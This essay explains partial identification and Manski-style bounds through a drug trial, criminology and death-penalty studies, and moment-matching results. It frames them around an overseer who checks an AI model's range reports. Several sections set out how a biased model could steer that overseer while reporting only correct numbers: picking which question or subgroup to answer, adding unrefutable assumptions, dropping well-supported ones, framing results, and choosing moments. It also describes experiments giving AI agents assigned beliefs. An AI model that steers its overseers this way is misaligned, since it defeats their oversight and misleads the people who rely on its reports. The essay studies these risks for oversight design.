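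Manski replies that such inconsistency matters only if it lowers welfare, and that when minimax regret selects a single option, it never selects one that another option beats or equals in every case. The rule also limits which new options can change the choice between the old ones. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) discusses axioms by the economist Jörg Stoye that imply minimax regret. One is that a new option can't change that choice if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good. The programme changed the decision only because it was the best option when the drug helps 20%. The hospital can therefore ignore new options that never beat all the old ones, but it has to check that any others really exist.

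A more common rule in medicine is to adopt a new treatment only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that it works no better than the old one on average. Manski objects that the test doesn't account for the size of the losses from a wrong choice. In a large trial, a 20-point gap would easily pass the test, so the hospital would buy the drug at a cost of 0.65, even though it can't be worth more than 0.60.

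### Splitting the patients

If the hospital can give the drug to some patients and not to others, the minimax-regret choice is to treat only a share of them. Manski's formula gives that share as the largest regret from not treating, divided by the sum of that regret and the largest regret from treating. Here that is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15), or 62.5%.

| Choice | Value if the drug helps 20% | Value if it helps 60% | Largest regret |
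|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Treat 62.5% | −0.094 | 0.156 | 0.094 |

Manski compares treating only some of the patients to not putting all one's eggs in one basket, but laws or norms may forbid treating identical patients differently. If the decision is all or nothing, the hospital can draw lots, though it will still end up treating either everyone or nobody. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that randomising can improve performance under minimax regret, which judges a procedure by its average result.

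Splitting often has the further advantage that people learn from the results. It wouldn't help much here, because it would only repeat the trial.

Manski treats the choice of rule as a "meta-choice" that the decision maker settles before the analysis. That suits an overseer who worries about steering. The lottery by Singh and colleagues also requires her to announce in advance how she will act on a report. But a model that is given the rule can identify which end of the range matters. Under minimax regret, understating the upper end as 49% would be enough to stop the treatment, so she has to check the ends as well as fix the rule. She has to check the cost of 0.35 just as carefully, because a cost of 0.41 would also reverse the decision.

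### Ranges that belong together

Suppose the hospital also asks about harm, and the model correctly answers that the drug helps 20% to 60% of patients and harms 0% to 40%. Both ranges are sharp, so the overseer gives each a penalty of zero.

The two ranges, 20% to 60% helped and 0% to 40% harmed, are misleading together. The trial fixes the average effect at +20 points, so the share helped is always 20 points higher than the share harmed. A reader who sees only the ranges could conclude that the drug might help 20% and harm 40%, or help 60% and harm nobody, but neither is possible. Someone who subtracts one range from the other would wrongly put the average effect anywhere between −20 and +60 points.

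This can decide whether the hospital needs a rule. If it counts a patient harmed as heavily as a patient helped, treatment is worth 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 whatever the mix of patients, so every rule leads to not treating. With only the two separate ranges, the value seems to lie anywhere from −0.55 to 0.25, so the decision could again depend on the rule. If the hospital counts each harm twice, the value before costs runs from −0.2 to 0.2, while using the separate ranges gives −0.6 to 0.6.

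The link also determines how unevenly the drug affects patients. Kallus proved that for yes-or-no outcomes, the overall average effect and the share harmed determine the average effect on the worst-affected part of a population. For the worst-affected half of the trial's patients, that average is between −60 points and zero. It is zero if the drug harms nobody. If the drug harms 40% of patients, the worst-affected half consists of those patients and another 10% whom it helps, for a net loss of 30 patients out of every 50, or −60 points.

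Links like this are common. *Lost in the Bins* (2026) considers a treatment's effect on the people who received it and its effect on everyone. The second is a weighted average of the first and the effect on the untreated, so the lowest possible value of one can't occur with the highest possible value of the other. *Partial identification and unmeasured confounding with multiple treatments and multiple outcomes* (2023) points out that reporting quantities jointly is useful because fixing one can make the range for another much shorter. In the drug trial, the range shrinks to a single value. If later evidence showed that the drug harms 10% of patients, it would have to help exactly 30%.

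Qi and Xiong (2026), in *The Missing Corner*, showed when subtracting one sharp range from another is safe. They consider several sets of records in which people respond to treatment in the same way but differ in who gets treated. For each set, the analyst assumes limits on how likely people of any response type were to receive treatment. Each set of records then restricts both the recovery rate if everyone were treated and the rate if nobody were. Qi and Xiong proved that subtracting the two ranges always gives the sharp range for the average effect if and only if the limits are the same in every set of records. Otherwise, subtraction gives too wide a range for some data. In one of their examples, the upper end of the subtracted range is about 4 points too high. They also constructed pairs of data sets that have identical separate ranges, but only one data set in each pair shows whether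 the treatment does more good than harm on average, so a reader who has only the separate ranges can't tell whether the data are enough to answer that question.

The overseer can avoid the problem by asking for the range of whatever the hospital cares about, such as the percentage of patients helped minus twice the percentage harmed. For the drug trial, this is the same linear program with a different objective. If the hospital hasn't decided how to weigh harm, the model can report that the drug harms between 0% and 40% of patients and that the percentage it helps is 20 points higher than the percentage it harms. The witness models already contain this information, since each one describes a complete population.

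### Choosing the question

A model that can't shade an answer may still influence which question it answers. Take the trial with the blood marker, which half of the patients carry. All of these ranges are sharp:

| Question | Range |
|---|---|
| What share of carriers does the drug help? | 80% to 90% |
| What share of all patients does it help? | 40% to 60% |
| What share of non-carriers does it harm? | 40% to 70% |
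| What share of all patients does it harm if only carriers take it? | 0% to 5% |

A model with the goal of getting the hospital to buy the drug could start with the first row or the last, and one with the goal of getting it banned could start with the third. The last row also describes a better policy than treating everyone, so requiring the model to report only on all patients together would hide useful information. It's safer for the overseer to require ranges for all patients and for every subgroup she has named in advance, and to let the model add others.

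Another way to change the question is to replace it with one that has a single answer. Manski criticises economists for doing this when they study an instrument, and calls it sacrificing relevance for certitude. In the irrigation story from the tests of AI agents, it would mean reporting the effect only on farmers whom the subsidy persuades to irrigate, even if the policy would affect every farmer. In the drug trial, it would mean answering "20 points" when the hospital had asked how many patients the drug helps.

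Even with the question fixed, the model can describe the same result in different ways: "the drug helps at least a fifth of patients", "it may help most patients", "it may harm nobody" or "it may harm up to two in five".

### How people read a range

The trial gives no reason to think that 40% is more likely than 20% or 60%. Readers tend to make their own assumptions about which values are likelier. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) examined these assumptions in three studies. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the design. Participants saw ranges for various quantities, with no information about which values were likelier, and chose between three descriptions: all values are equally likely, the middle values are likelier, or the extremes are likelier. Most answers were split fairly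 evenly between the first two, and a small percentage of people chose the third. The results were similar whether the range was for a quantity such as temperature or for a probability.

People who were better with numbers more often thought the middle values were likelier. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate participants were more inclined to treat the values as about equally likely. An overseer therefore can't assume that expert readers will all understand a bare range the same way.

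All three descriptions are wrong for an identified set. A reader who picks one has adopted a prior without noticing, and if she then acts on the outcome she expects, whether the hospital treats depends on that prior.

Dieckmann and colleagues also found that people are more likely to favour the middle of a range when a best estimate appears beside it. A model could therefore steer readers toward the middle by adding "most likely 40%". It could support that estimate with a theorem Manski notes, that the midpoint is the minimax-regret prediction when the penalty is the squared error, but the theorem is about limiting the worst error and isn't evidence about the drug. A model that preferred 20% could argue that the simplest explanation of the trial is that the drug harms nobody, but Manski knows of no serious basis for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

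Readers' motivations and worldviews also affect which values in an ambiguous range they consider likely, as *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) showed in two studies. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability didn't explain the effect. It weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, and the European guide adds that a graph eliminated it in one case. An accurate graph of an identified set would have no curve, so the model would have to state that the data don't favour any value in the range. It is an open question whether readers would understand that sentence as well as they understand a graph.

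Verbal labels carry a similar risk. In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested labels that describe uncertainty as high or low. The labels drew attention to information that people might otherwise have missed, but some participants gave the labels so much weight that their choices conflicted with their own values. When the question was about a specific possible outcome, participants did better with numerical ranges.

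### The case against false precision

A range is still more useful than a single number. A hospital told only "20%" will reject the drug and one told only "60%" will buy it, and neither will know that it had a choice to make. With the range, the hospital can at least see that its decision depends on how it handles uncertainty, and it can ask for more data.

Manski has argued for years against what he calls incredible certitude, or exact findings that rest on weak support. *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) lists six practices that produce it. One is "duelling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. Two AI models that confidently answered "20%" and "60%" would do the same, although they could agree on the range. Manski has since applied the criticism to climate policy. Northwestern University (2026) reports that he faults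 both mainstream and contrarian scientists for firm predictions that the science can't support.

One objection to ranges is that decision makers want a single number. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls presenting early work on bounds at a conference in 1988, where the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski considers several versions of this argument. He finds little evidence that the public in general can't cope with uncertainty, since people vary widely in how they handle it. He grants that a single number makes a decision easier and can help a group coordinate, but the decision may be worse if the number is wrong.

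*Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* (University of Cambridge, 2020) summarises experiments, including one on the BBC News website, which suggest that a source can admit uncertainty without losing readers' trust. Numerical ranges in news reports helped people grasp how uncertain a figure was, and they continued to trust the figures and their sources.

Some institutions have to give one number. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what proposed laws will cost, and in 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests that the office publish a low and a high figure and, if it must also publish a single one, use a fixed convention for where in the interval that figure lies. An overseer using an AI model could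 do the same. If a form has room for only one number, she can enter the midpoint of the checked range herself and label it as a convention, so that the model doesn't choose the number.

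## How the choice of assumptions moves the range

Every check described so far took the assumptions, A, as given. But a set-valued report includes its assumptions, so a model that writes the whole report also proposes A. A model biased toward a particular answer can search for an assumption that leads to it and then accurately report the resulting range.

### One trial, five ranges

The table shows how the ranges for the drug trial change when the model adds one assumption to random assignment. Each range is the narrowest that the trial data and the assumption beside it allow. The last column gives the value of treating everyone, before costs, to a hospital that counts harming one patient as heavily as helping two.

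| Added assumption | Share helped | Value of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 60% | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| The drug harms nobody (monotonicity) | 20% | 0.20 |
| The drug harms at most 10% | 20% to 30% | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| A patient's two outcomes are independent | 36% | 0.04 |
| The drug harms at least 30% | 50% to 60% | −0.20 to −0.10 |

The share helped is always 20 points higher than the share harmed, so any limit on the share harmed also limits the share helped. The share harmed can't exceed 40%, which is why the last range stops at 60%. Independence means that knowing whether a patient would recover with the drug doesn't help predict whether she would recover without it, which gives the earlier figure of 0.6 × 0.6.

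With no added assumption, the treatment's net benefit could be positive or negative, so the hospital needs a decision rule. If the hospital assumes the drug harms at most 10% of patients, and the drug is cheap enough, treating everyone is better than treating no one at every value in the range. If it assumes the drug harms at least 30%, treating everyone is worse at every value. A model can therefore steer the hospital to either decision through its choice of assumption, even if every number it reports is correct.

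The grade based on computed bounds doesn't help here. The overseer adds the assumption to her linear program as a constraint, such as d ≤ 0.1, and solves it again. The new upper end is 0.3, and the model can prove it. h can't exceed 0.3, because h = 0.2 + d, and it equals 0.3 in a population that fits the trial, where the drug helps 30% and harms 10%, while 30% recover either way and 30% never recover. All five reports therefore get a penalty of zero.

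### An assumption for every answer

With a suitable assumption, the model can report any single number from 20% to 60%, or any range between them, as well as the five ranges in the table. Take any share h from 0.2 to 0.6, and suppose the drug helps h of patients and harms h − 0.2, while 0.6 − h recover either way and 0.6 − h never recover. None of these shares is negative, they add up to 1, and they produce the trial's results. So the assumption that the drug harms exactly h − 0.2 of patients fits the data and leaves h as the only answer. For example, the model can report 35% by assuming that the drug harms 15%, or 25% to 32% by assuming that it harms between 5% and 12%.

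An overseer might well be suspicious of "exactly 15%". But the same answers follow from assumptions that sound more like ordinary statistics. Let ρ be the correlation between a patient's outcome with the drug and her outcome without it. For two yes-or-no outcomes, the share who recover either way is

p₁p₀ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₀(1 − p₀) ),

which in this trial is 0.24 + 0.24ρ. Subtracting it from the 60% who recover with the drug gives a share helped of 0.36 − 0.24ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 24%, zero gives 36%, and −0.5 gives 48%. Correlations from −1 to 2/3 cover the whole range from 60% down to 20%. (A higher one would need more than 40% of patients to recover either way, and only 40% recover without the drug.)

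A model could write that it assumes a moderate correlation of 0.5 because healthier patients tend to do better with or without treatment. This reason favours a positive correlation over a negative one, but not 0.5 over 0.1. The trial contains no information for choosing between those two values because no patient is observed both with and without treatment.

The argument works for any counterfactual question. By definition, every answer q in I(P, A) comes from some causal model M that satisfies A and generates P. Let B be an assumption that is true of M and fixes the answer at q. Then

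I(P, A and B) = {q},

and the data can't refute B, because M satisfies B and generates exactly those data. An overseer who accepts every assumption that the data can't refute has therefore left the AI model as free as it was when it gave single numbers.

The overseer can reduce the model's freedom to steer the answer only by accepting fewer assumptions. The model can reach any answer that lies in the range for at least one acceptable set of assumptions. If the overseer rejects any assumption under which the drug harms more than 10% of patients, the model can steer the answer only between 20% and 30%. So how much asking for ranges helps depends on who decides which assumptions are acceptable, and on what grounds.

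### Paying for narrow ranges

An overseer has good reason to want narrow ranges. A model that may choose its own assumptions can choose none, not even random assignment, and report a very wide range that is sharp but of little use. The overseer might therefore penalize wide ranges.

Suppose the penalty is one point per unit of width. The original range then loses 0.4 points, and the range under "at most 10% are harmed" loses 0.1. Monotonicity loses nothing, and neither does any other assumption that leaves a single answer, so every number from 20% to 60% ties for the best score. The model therefore has an incentive to make an assumption strong enough to remove the range, but no incentive to choose one such assumption over another. The overseer again gets a single number, now with a sentence justifying it.

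Economists also face this trade-off. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) restates what he named the law of decreasing credibility in 2003: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Part of this follows from logic. If the drug harms nobody, it also harms at most 10% of people, so the first assumption can't be more probable than the second. Analysts therefore face a dilemma, because stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that deserve less belief. Manski adds that better data can ease the dilemma but can't entirely remove it.

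Penalizing wide ranges rewards strong conclusions whether or not they are credible, because the overseer can measure width by subtraction but has no such measure of credibility. Manski thinks econometrics also came to favor strong conclusions over credible ones, though nobody designed a score that rewarded them. Over several decades, researchers weakened the assumptions of their early models, but they mostly kept assumptions strong enough to yield a single answer. AI models already do this too. In the irrigation story, Claude Opus 4.8 simply assumed the linear relationships it needed to give a single answer.

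### Dropping an assumption

A model can also steer its answer by assuming too little. Researchers assigned the drug at random in the trial, and if they recorded how, there is little reason to doubt it. If the model leaves that assumption out anyway, and half of the patients received the drug, the share helped could be anything from zero to 60%, and the average effect anything from −40 to +60 points. Both ranges are sharp for the assumptions listed, and the report looks modest, but it has lost the finding that the drug raises recovery by 20 points.

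The effect of assumptions is less obvious when the hospital has both a trial and records of patients who chose for themselves. In the earlier example, combining the two showed that the drug must harm at least 10% of patients. That conclusion assumes that both sets of patients come from the same population and that the drug works the same way for both. If the model does not assume this, the lower limit on harm goes back to zero, and a manufacturer can again say that its drug may harm nobody.

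Whether dropping the assumption counts as steering depends on the facts. If the hospital recruited trial patients at random from the people in its records, and they took the drug under ordinary conditions, the assumption is well supported and dropping it hides a real danger. If the trial admitted only healthy volunteers, dropping it is good practice. An overseer who penalised all strong assumptions would reward the omission in both cases, so she has to check whether the evidence supports each assumption, including those left out.

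### Something to dispute

Stating the assumption behind a number gives readers something specific to dispute. A doctor who reads only "the drug helps 35% of patients" can only accept or reject the figure. If she reads "35%, assuming that it harms 15%", she can ask where the 15% comes from. She may know how the drug works and which patients it could endanger. If she concludes that it can't harm more than 5%, she can work out that it helps between 20% and 25%. She can also notice if the same model's answers assume no harm from one company's drugs and a lot of harm from a competitor's.

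This improves on point reports, but only if the reader knows something that bears on the assumption. Doctors know something about side effects, but few have experience that bears on a correlation of 0.5 between two outcomes that never occur in the same patient, and a model could avoid an argument by putting its assumption in that form. A dispute may also go on for decades. Criminology gives some idea of what to expect, because researchers there have stated their assumptions and argued over them in public.

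### Two accounts of how judges decide

The Utah study of juvenile offenders, used earlier to compare decision rules, is one of the clearest cases. Charles Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin published it in 1998. *Manski Bounds* (2008), a set of lecture notes by the economist Tabarrok, gives the numbers. The data cover 13,197 young people. Judges confined 11% of them, and 77% of that group reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the others.

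If judges had sentenced at random, these rates would mean that confinement raises reoffending by 18 percentage points. With no assumption about how judges chose sentences, the effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 55 points to an increase of about 45. Manski and Nagin then tried two different assumptions about how judges choose sentences.

The first assumption, "outcome optimisation", is that judges correctly estimate how likely each offender is to reoffend under either sentence and choose the sentence with the lower risk. Of the confined offenders, 77% reoffended, so at least 77% would have reoffended if judges had not confined them. Confinement can have lowered their rate by at most 23 points, and because they are 11% of all offenders, it can have lowered the overall rate by at most 2.5 points. Between 59% and 100% of the offenders whom judges did not confine would have reoffended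 if confined, so confining everyone could raise the overall rate by up to 36.5 points.

In the second account, "skimming", judges confine the offenders with the highest risk, whether or not confinement does any good, perhaps to punish them or to avoid blame. The confined group would then have reoffended at a higher rate than the others under either sentence. So at most 77% of the others would have reoffended if confined, and at least 59% of the confined group would have reoffended if not confined. Under this account, confinement raises reoffending by at most 18 percentage points and may cut it by as much as 55.

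At this stage the two ranges still overlap. Manski and Nagin then assumed that offenders in all court districts respond to a given sentence in the same way. Judges in some districts confine more offenders than judges in others. Under this assumption, each district's data give a separate range for the same effect, and the true effect must lie in all of them. The table shows the change in reoffending, in percentage points, by number of earlier referrals to the juvenile courts.

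| Earlier referrals | Outcome optimisation | With districts | Skimming | With districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 to +50 | +6 to +46 | −48 to +9 | −43 to +3 |
| One | −3 to +26 | +7 to +19 | −65 to +7 | −59 to −8 |
| Two or more | −4 to +13 | +2 to +6 | −65 to +2 | −62 to −11 |

Under the district assumption, the first account implies that confinement makes every group reoffend more. The second implies that it makes offenders with earlier referrals reoffend less and increases reoffending among the rest at most slightly. The ranges for the two accounts no longer overlap in any row. Tabarrok concludes that the findings depend much more on the assumptions about how judges assign sentences than on the data.

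So two analysts could both have given ranges, stated every assumption and done the arithmetic correctly, and still have given a legislature opposite advice. But the legislature would at least have known to ask whether Utah's judges in the early 1970s tried to prevent reoffending or confined the worst cases whether or not that prevented it. Somebody could have interviewed the judges or read their reasoning to find out. If the analysts had given only single estimates, one positive and one negative, the legislature would not have known to ask this.

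### Homicide and the death penalty

Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, apply the same method to a more heated argument. No American state could lawfully execute anyone in 1975. By 1977, after a Supreme Court ruling, 32 states with 70% of the population had death penalty statutes. These are the homicides per 100,000 residents:

| | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States with a statute in 1977 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
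| States without one | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| All states | 9.6 | 8.8 |

An analyst can get three answers from the first two rows, each correct under its own assumptions:

- Comparing the states that adopted a statute with themselves two years earlier gives −0.6, so the statutes appear to prevent homicides. This assumes that nothing else would have changed the rate in those states.
- Comparing the two groups of states in 1977 gives +2.8, so the statutes appear to cause homicides. This assumes that states adopted them as if by lottery.
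- Comparing the changes in the two groups gives +0.5. This assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the statutes.

The first and third figures can be read as the effect on the whole country only if the analyst also assumes that a statute would have had the same effect in the states that didn't adopt one. Manski and Pepper find it hard to justify any of the three sets of assumptions. The first looks especially doubtful, because homicide also fell in the states without a statute.

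In their own analysis, they assume only that if a group of states had had the opposite policy, its average homicide rate would have been no higher than 35, slightly above the highest rate any state recorded in those two years. If every state had had a statute in 1977, the rate would have been 9.7 for the 70% of the population whose states did have one and between 0 and 35 for the rest, so the national rate would have been between 6.8 and 17.3. If no state had had one, the national rate would have been between 2.1 and 26.6, by the same reasoning. The effect of the statutes therefore lies between −19.8 and +15.2.

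They narrow this range by assuming that the average effect was the same in both years. Let β be the change in the national homicide rate between 1975 and 1977 that would have happened with the policy held fixed. Since no state had the death penalty in 1975, when the rate was 9.6, the rate without it in 1977 would have been 9.6 + β. Subtracting this from 6.8 and 17.3 gives an effect of between

−2.8 − β and 7.7 − β.

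Nobody can observe β, because most of the country changed its policy. If β was zero, the effect lies between −2.8 and +7.7. If homicide would have fallen by 3 or more anyway, the statutes raised it, and if it would have risen by 8 or more, they reduced it. For any β in between, the data don't show whether the statutes raised or reduced homicide.

Stronger assumptions bring these two beliefs closer together. About 90% of recorded state homicide rates were between 2 and 15. If the unobserved average rates also fell within those limits, the turning points move to about −2 and +2. If we instead keep the original cap of 35 but assume that the effect and β were the same in all four regions of the country, only one turning point remains, at −0.5. The statutes would then have raised the homicide rate by 0.4 if β was −1 and lowered it by 1.6 if β was +1. A difference of two homicides per 100,000 in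 the unobserved trend can therefore reverse the direction of the effect.

Manski and Pepper don't recommend any of these assumptions. They publish a graph of the range for each value of β and invite readers to apply their own beliefs, which shows in practice why it helps to state assumptions. But they write that data on sanctions and murder rates can't settle the debate without a consensus on the assumptions, though data combined with weak assumptions can still set limits to it.

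Earlier studies of the death penalty reported single numbers, which hid the same sensitivity to assumptions. Manski and Pepper cite a reanalysis in which John Donohue and Justin Wolfers made a seemingly trivial change to a published model, and the estimate went from eighteen lives saved per execution to eighteen lives lost.

The debate over laws that let people carry concealed handguns has followed a similar course. Horowitz (2005), in *Statistical Issues in the Evaluation of the Effects of Right-to-Carry Laws*, wrote that estimates of the laws' effect on crime conflicted and were sensitive to quite minor changes in data and models. He saw little chance that non-experimental data would ever yield persuasive conclusions. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) systematically varied the modelling assumptions and found that each type of change they examined altered the estimates substantially. Manski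 and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, replaced the usual assumptions with limits on how much crime may vary across time and place, and applied these limits to Virginia, Maryland and Illinois.

These researchers may all have acted in good faith, choosing the assumptions they found most reasonable. Someone who chose assumptions to reach a particular conclusion could move the range at least as far, and three theoretical papers show how far.

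### A false correlation from true data

Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, imagine an analyst who wants to show that two variables are strongly correlated when they aren't. He has unlimited data that he can't tamper with, but he can choose which other variables to include and how to connect them in a causal diagram. He then fits a linear regression for each link and computes the correlation the whole system implies.

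One example is a drug company that wants to link the dose of a new drug to ten-year survival. The drug is too new for ten-year data, so the company picks a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood. A short experiment shows how the biomarker correlates with the dose, and old records show how it correlates with survival. If the dose affects survival only through the biomarker, the correlation between dose and survival is the product of those two correlations.

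Suppose dose and survival are uncorrelated. A marker that closely follows dose then can't also closely follow survival. If a is the marker's correlation with dose and b is its correlation with survival, then a² + b² ≤ 1. The product ab is at most 0.5, which it reaches when both correlations are about 0.71. If the company finds the right marker, it can therefore report a correlation of 0.5 when the true correlation is zero.

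If two of the three correlations are 0.71, the third can be anything from 0 to 1 (its identified set). If we assume that the drug works only through the marker, the range narrows to a single value, 0.5, but nobody can refute that assumption until the ten-year data arrive.

Longer chains allow larger errors. For n variables in total and a true correlation of r, Eliaz and colleagues proved that the largest correlation the analyst can produce is

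( cos( arccos(r) / (n − 1) ) )ⁿ⁻¹.

Geometrically, each variable in the formula is an arrow, and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Uncorrelated variables are at 90 degrees. The analyst adds intermediate arrows at equal steps between two arrows, so that each is fairly close to the next, and the chain model multiplies the cosines of the angles between neighboring arrows.

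| Variables in the chain | Largest correlation when the truth is 0 | Largest when the truth is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

With enough variables, the figure comes as close to 1 as the analyst likes, whatever the true correlation.

The formula accounts for one check by the audience, that the fitted model reproduces the mean and variance of each variable. Eliaz and colleagues chose this test because a lay audience could apply it. People would notice if a model predicted wild inflation when inflation has been stable, but they seldom check correlations. A chain always passes the test, but some other tricks fail it. For example, the analyst could reach 0.71 with only three variables by using a single regression and a badly chosen control variable, but the model's variance for the outcome would be far off.

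An analyst can reach the theorem's upper limit only if suitable variables exist. Eliaz and colleagues looked for such variables in World Health Organization data on countries. With ten candidate variables, the false correlations were modest, but with several hundred they approached 0.5. For example, urban population and liver cancer deaths among men are almost uncorrelated across countries, but putting coal consumption between them gives a correlation of 0.43. The chain sounds plausible, with cities burning coal and coal causing cancer, but anyone who looked at the two variables directly would see that it is wrong. The results apply to linear models and very large samples, and only partially cover yes-or-no variables.

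### Persuading by explaining the data

The audience in that theorem applies a fixed test, described in *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019). The data are public, and the persuader offers only a way to interpret them. A reader accepts his interpretation if it makes the data more probable, given what she already believed, than the other interpretations she has heard.

In the main example, a founder's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. She starts with no idea of the founder's chance of success, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If that chance is the same for all five companies and the sixth, as it is in the example, she should give the sixth a 57% probability of success. The founder suggests that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies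 count, which would raise the probability to 80%.

The founder's false model also fits the record better than the true one. The probability of this exact record is 1.7% under the true model and 8.3% under the founder's, because a run of failures followed by a run of successes is less surprising if something changed in between. An investor who judges by fit will choose the wrong model even after hearing the right one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that this happens most easily when the data are very random under the true model. More data don't necessarily help, since a longer record gives the founder more points at which to claim that things changed.

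The need to fit the data limits a persuader to some extent. A model that makes the data unsurprising gives the reader little reason to change her mind, so the models that fit best move her beliefs least. To move her beliefs a long way, a persuader has to use a model that fits worse, which she may reject for one that explains the data better.

In this theory, competing persuaders mostly cancel out the data's effect on beliefs instead of exposing each other's false models. Suppose a rival tells the investor that the record was bound to look like this whatever the founder's ability. This account gives the record a probability of 100%, so if she is willing to consider it, she will prefer it to both of the others. But it makes the record worthless as evidence, so her estimate returns to the 50% she started with, below the correct 57%. Competition pushes every persuader towards explanations that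 fit too well, so readers learn too little from the evidence. Even a persuader who wants the reader to hold correct beliefs may do better with a false model that fits closely and happens to lead to those beliefs.

These results assume a reader who can't think of new models herself, has no prior opinion about which models are likely, and doesn't allow for the persuader having seen the data before choosing a model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main conclusions still hold when readers are more sceptical of biased persuaders or average over several models. Persuaders also do better when they can send each reader a private message suited to her beliefs, which an AI model that talks to each user separately could do.

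The persuader's task is easier in the drug trial than in the founder's case. Once the two recovery rates are fixed, monotonicity, independence and a harm of 30% all make the trial's results equally probable, so fit to the data doesn't restrain the persuader the way it restrains the founder. If two AI models argue for different assumptions, the overseer can't use the trial's results to tell which of them is right.

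### Choosing which facts to match

Economists often work with models that they know to be only approximately true. They select a few summary figures from the data, called moments, such as averages, variances or quantiles, and look for the parameter values at which the model reproduces them. When the model is wrong, the answer can depend on which moments they select, even in a large sample. If the model were exactly right, any informative choice would lead to the same answer in a large enough sample.

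Suppose an analyst models the length of an illness with an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is the mean. In the data, the average illness lasts 10 days, half of the patients recover within 5 days, and 10% are still ill after 30. Matching the average gives a mean of 10 days, matching the median gives 7.2, and matching the share still ill after 30 days gives 13. All three choices are reasonable, and the model exactly fits whichever statistic the analyst chose.

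Andrews and Sanders (2026) proved in *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* that there is practically no limit to how far this can go. For any parameter value a researcher wants, some finite list of moments makes that value the only solution. They build such a moment by taking an arbitrary feature of the data and subtracting a correction, which depends on how much more probable each observation is in reality than under the model with the desired parameter. With the right amount of correction, the moment's average in the data equals the average the model predicts.

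The theorem requires the model to be wrong and the researcher to know the true distribution of the data. It also requires technical conditions, such as that the possible parameter values are bounded and that the model's predictions change smoothly with them. The model with the desired parameter must also not rule out anything that really occurs, though Andrews and Sanders note that manipulation is even easier if it does. A researcher who has only a sample can often produce any estimate too, by choosing moments after seeing the sample.

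The estimates from such contrived moments are often not imprecise enough to warn the reader. Maximum likelihood, the standard method that uses all of the data, gives the smallest standard errors that the model allows. Compared with maximum likelihood, contrived moments widen a confidence interval by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − κ). Here κ measures how much of the mismatch between the model and reality shows up in the features that maximum likelihood uses to estimate the parameters. If κ is a half, the interval is up to 41% wider. If the mismatch lies almost entirely in other features, the interval is hardly any wider.

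Andrews and Sanders tested this on a published model of how shops change their prices when each change is costly. The model has two parameters, the number of products a firm prices together and a threshold for changing prices. With scanner data from shops, ordinary-looking moments such as averages of powers and quantiles already gave estimates that differed by far more than their margins of error. The researchers then picked twelve pairs of parameter values in advance and engineered moments to produce each pair. The resulting estimates were close to the targets. Compared with maximum likelihood, the standard errors for the number of products were 0.2% to 39% larger, with a median increase of 9.7%. For the threshold, the median increase was 17.2% and the largest was 214%, so reaching a target sometimes meant a much less precise estimate.

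In the drug trial, the data can't refute the assumption that the drug harms nobody. Here, other features of the price data would show that the model is wrong, but the reader doesn't see the misfit because the researcher reports only the moments that match. A referee might reject a moment that looks too contrived, a safeguard the theorem doesn't cover. But the estimates from ordinary powers and quantiles suggest that a researcher could move the estimate a long way with moments that nobody would question.

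Trying hundreds of specifications used to take a lot of time and expertise. Andrews and Sanders point out that AI coding tools have already greatly reduced the time and expertise needed, and they expect this trend to continue. They also warn that well-intentioned researchers can reach very different conclusions from the same data and model.

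## Experiments on analysts who choose their own assumptions

In 2026, several research groups let AI agents decide how to analyse a dataset and logged what the agents did. The logs give some idea of how much an agent's answer changes when it has a reason to prefer one result.

### Two beliefs, one dataset

The main experiment builds on a study of human researchers, in which dozens of teams used the same survey data to estimate how immigration affects public support for the welfare state. George Borjas and Nate Breznau reanalysed the results and found that anti-immigration teams tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, while pro-immigration teams tended to find that it raises support. But researchers who disagree about immigration may also differ in their training, so this comparison can't show that their beliefs caused the difference in estimates.

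Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got around this by assigning beliefs to AI agents. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Sonnet 4.6. They told each agent that it strongly favoured either tougher or looser immigration laws. Both groups then got the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, with no request for a particular result. They did the same for three other disputes: whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

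In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten specifications, saw the results and planned the next ten. A specification is the full set of choices that turns data into an estimate, such as which people to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use. At the end, the agent picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports.

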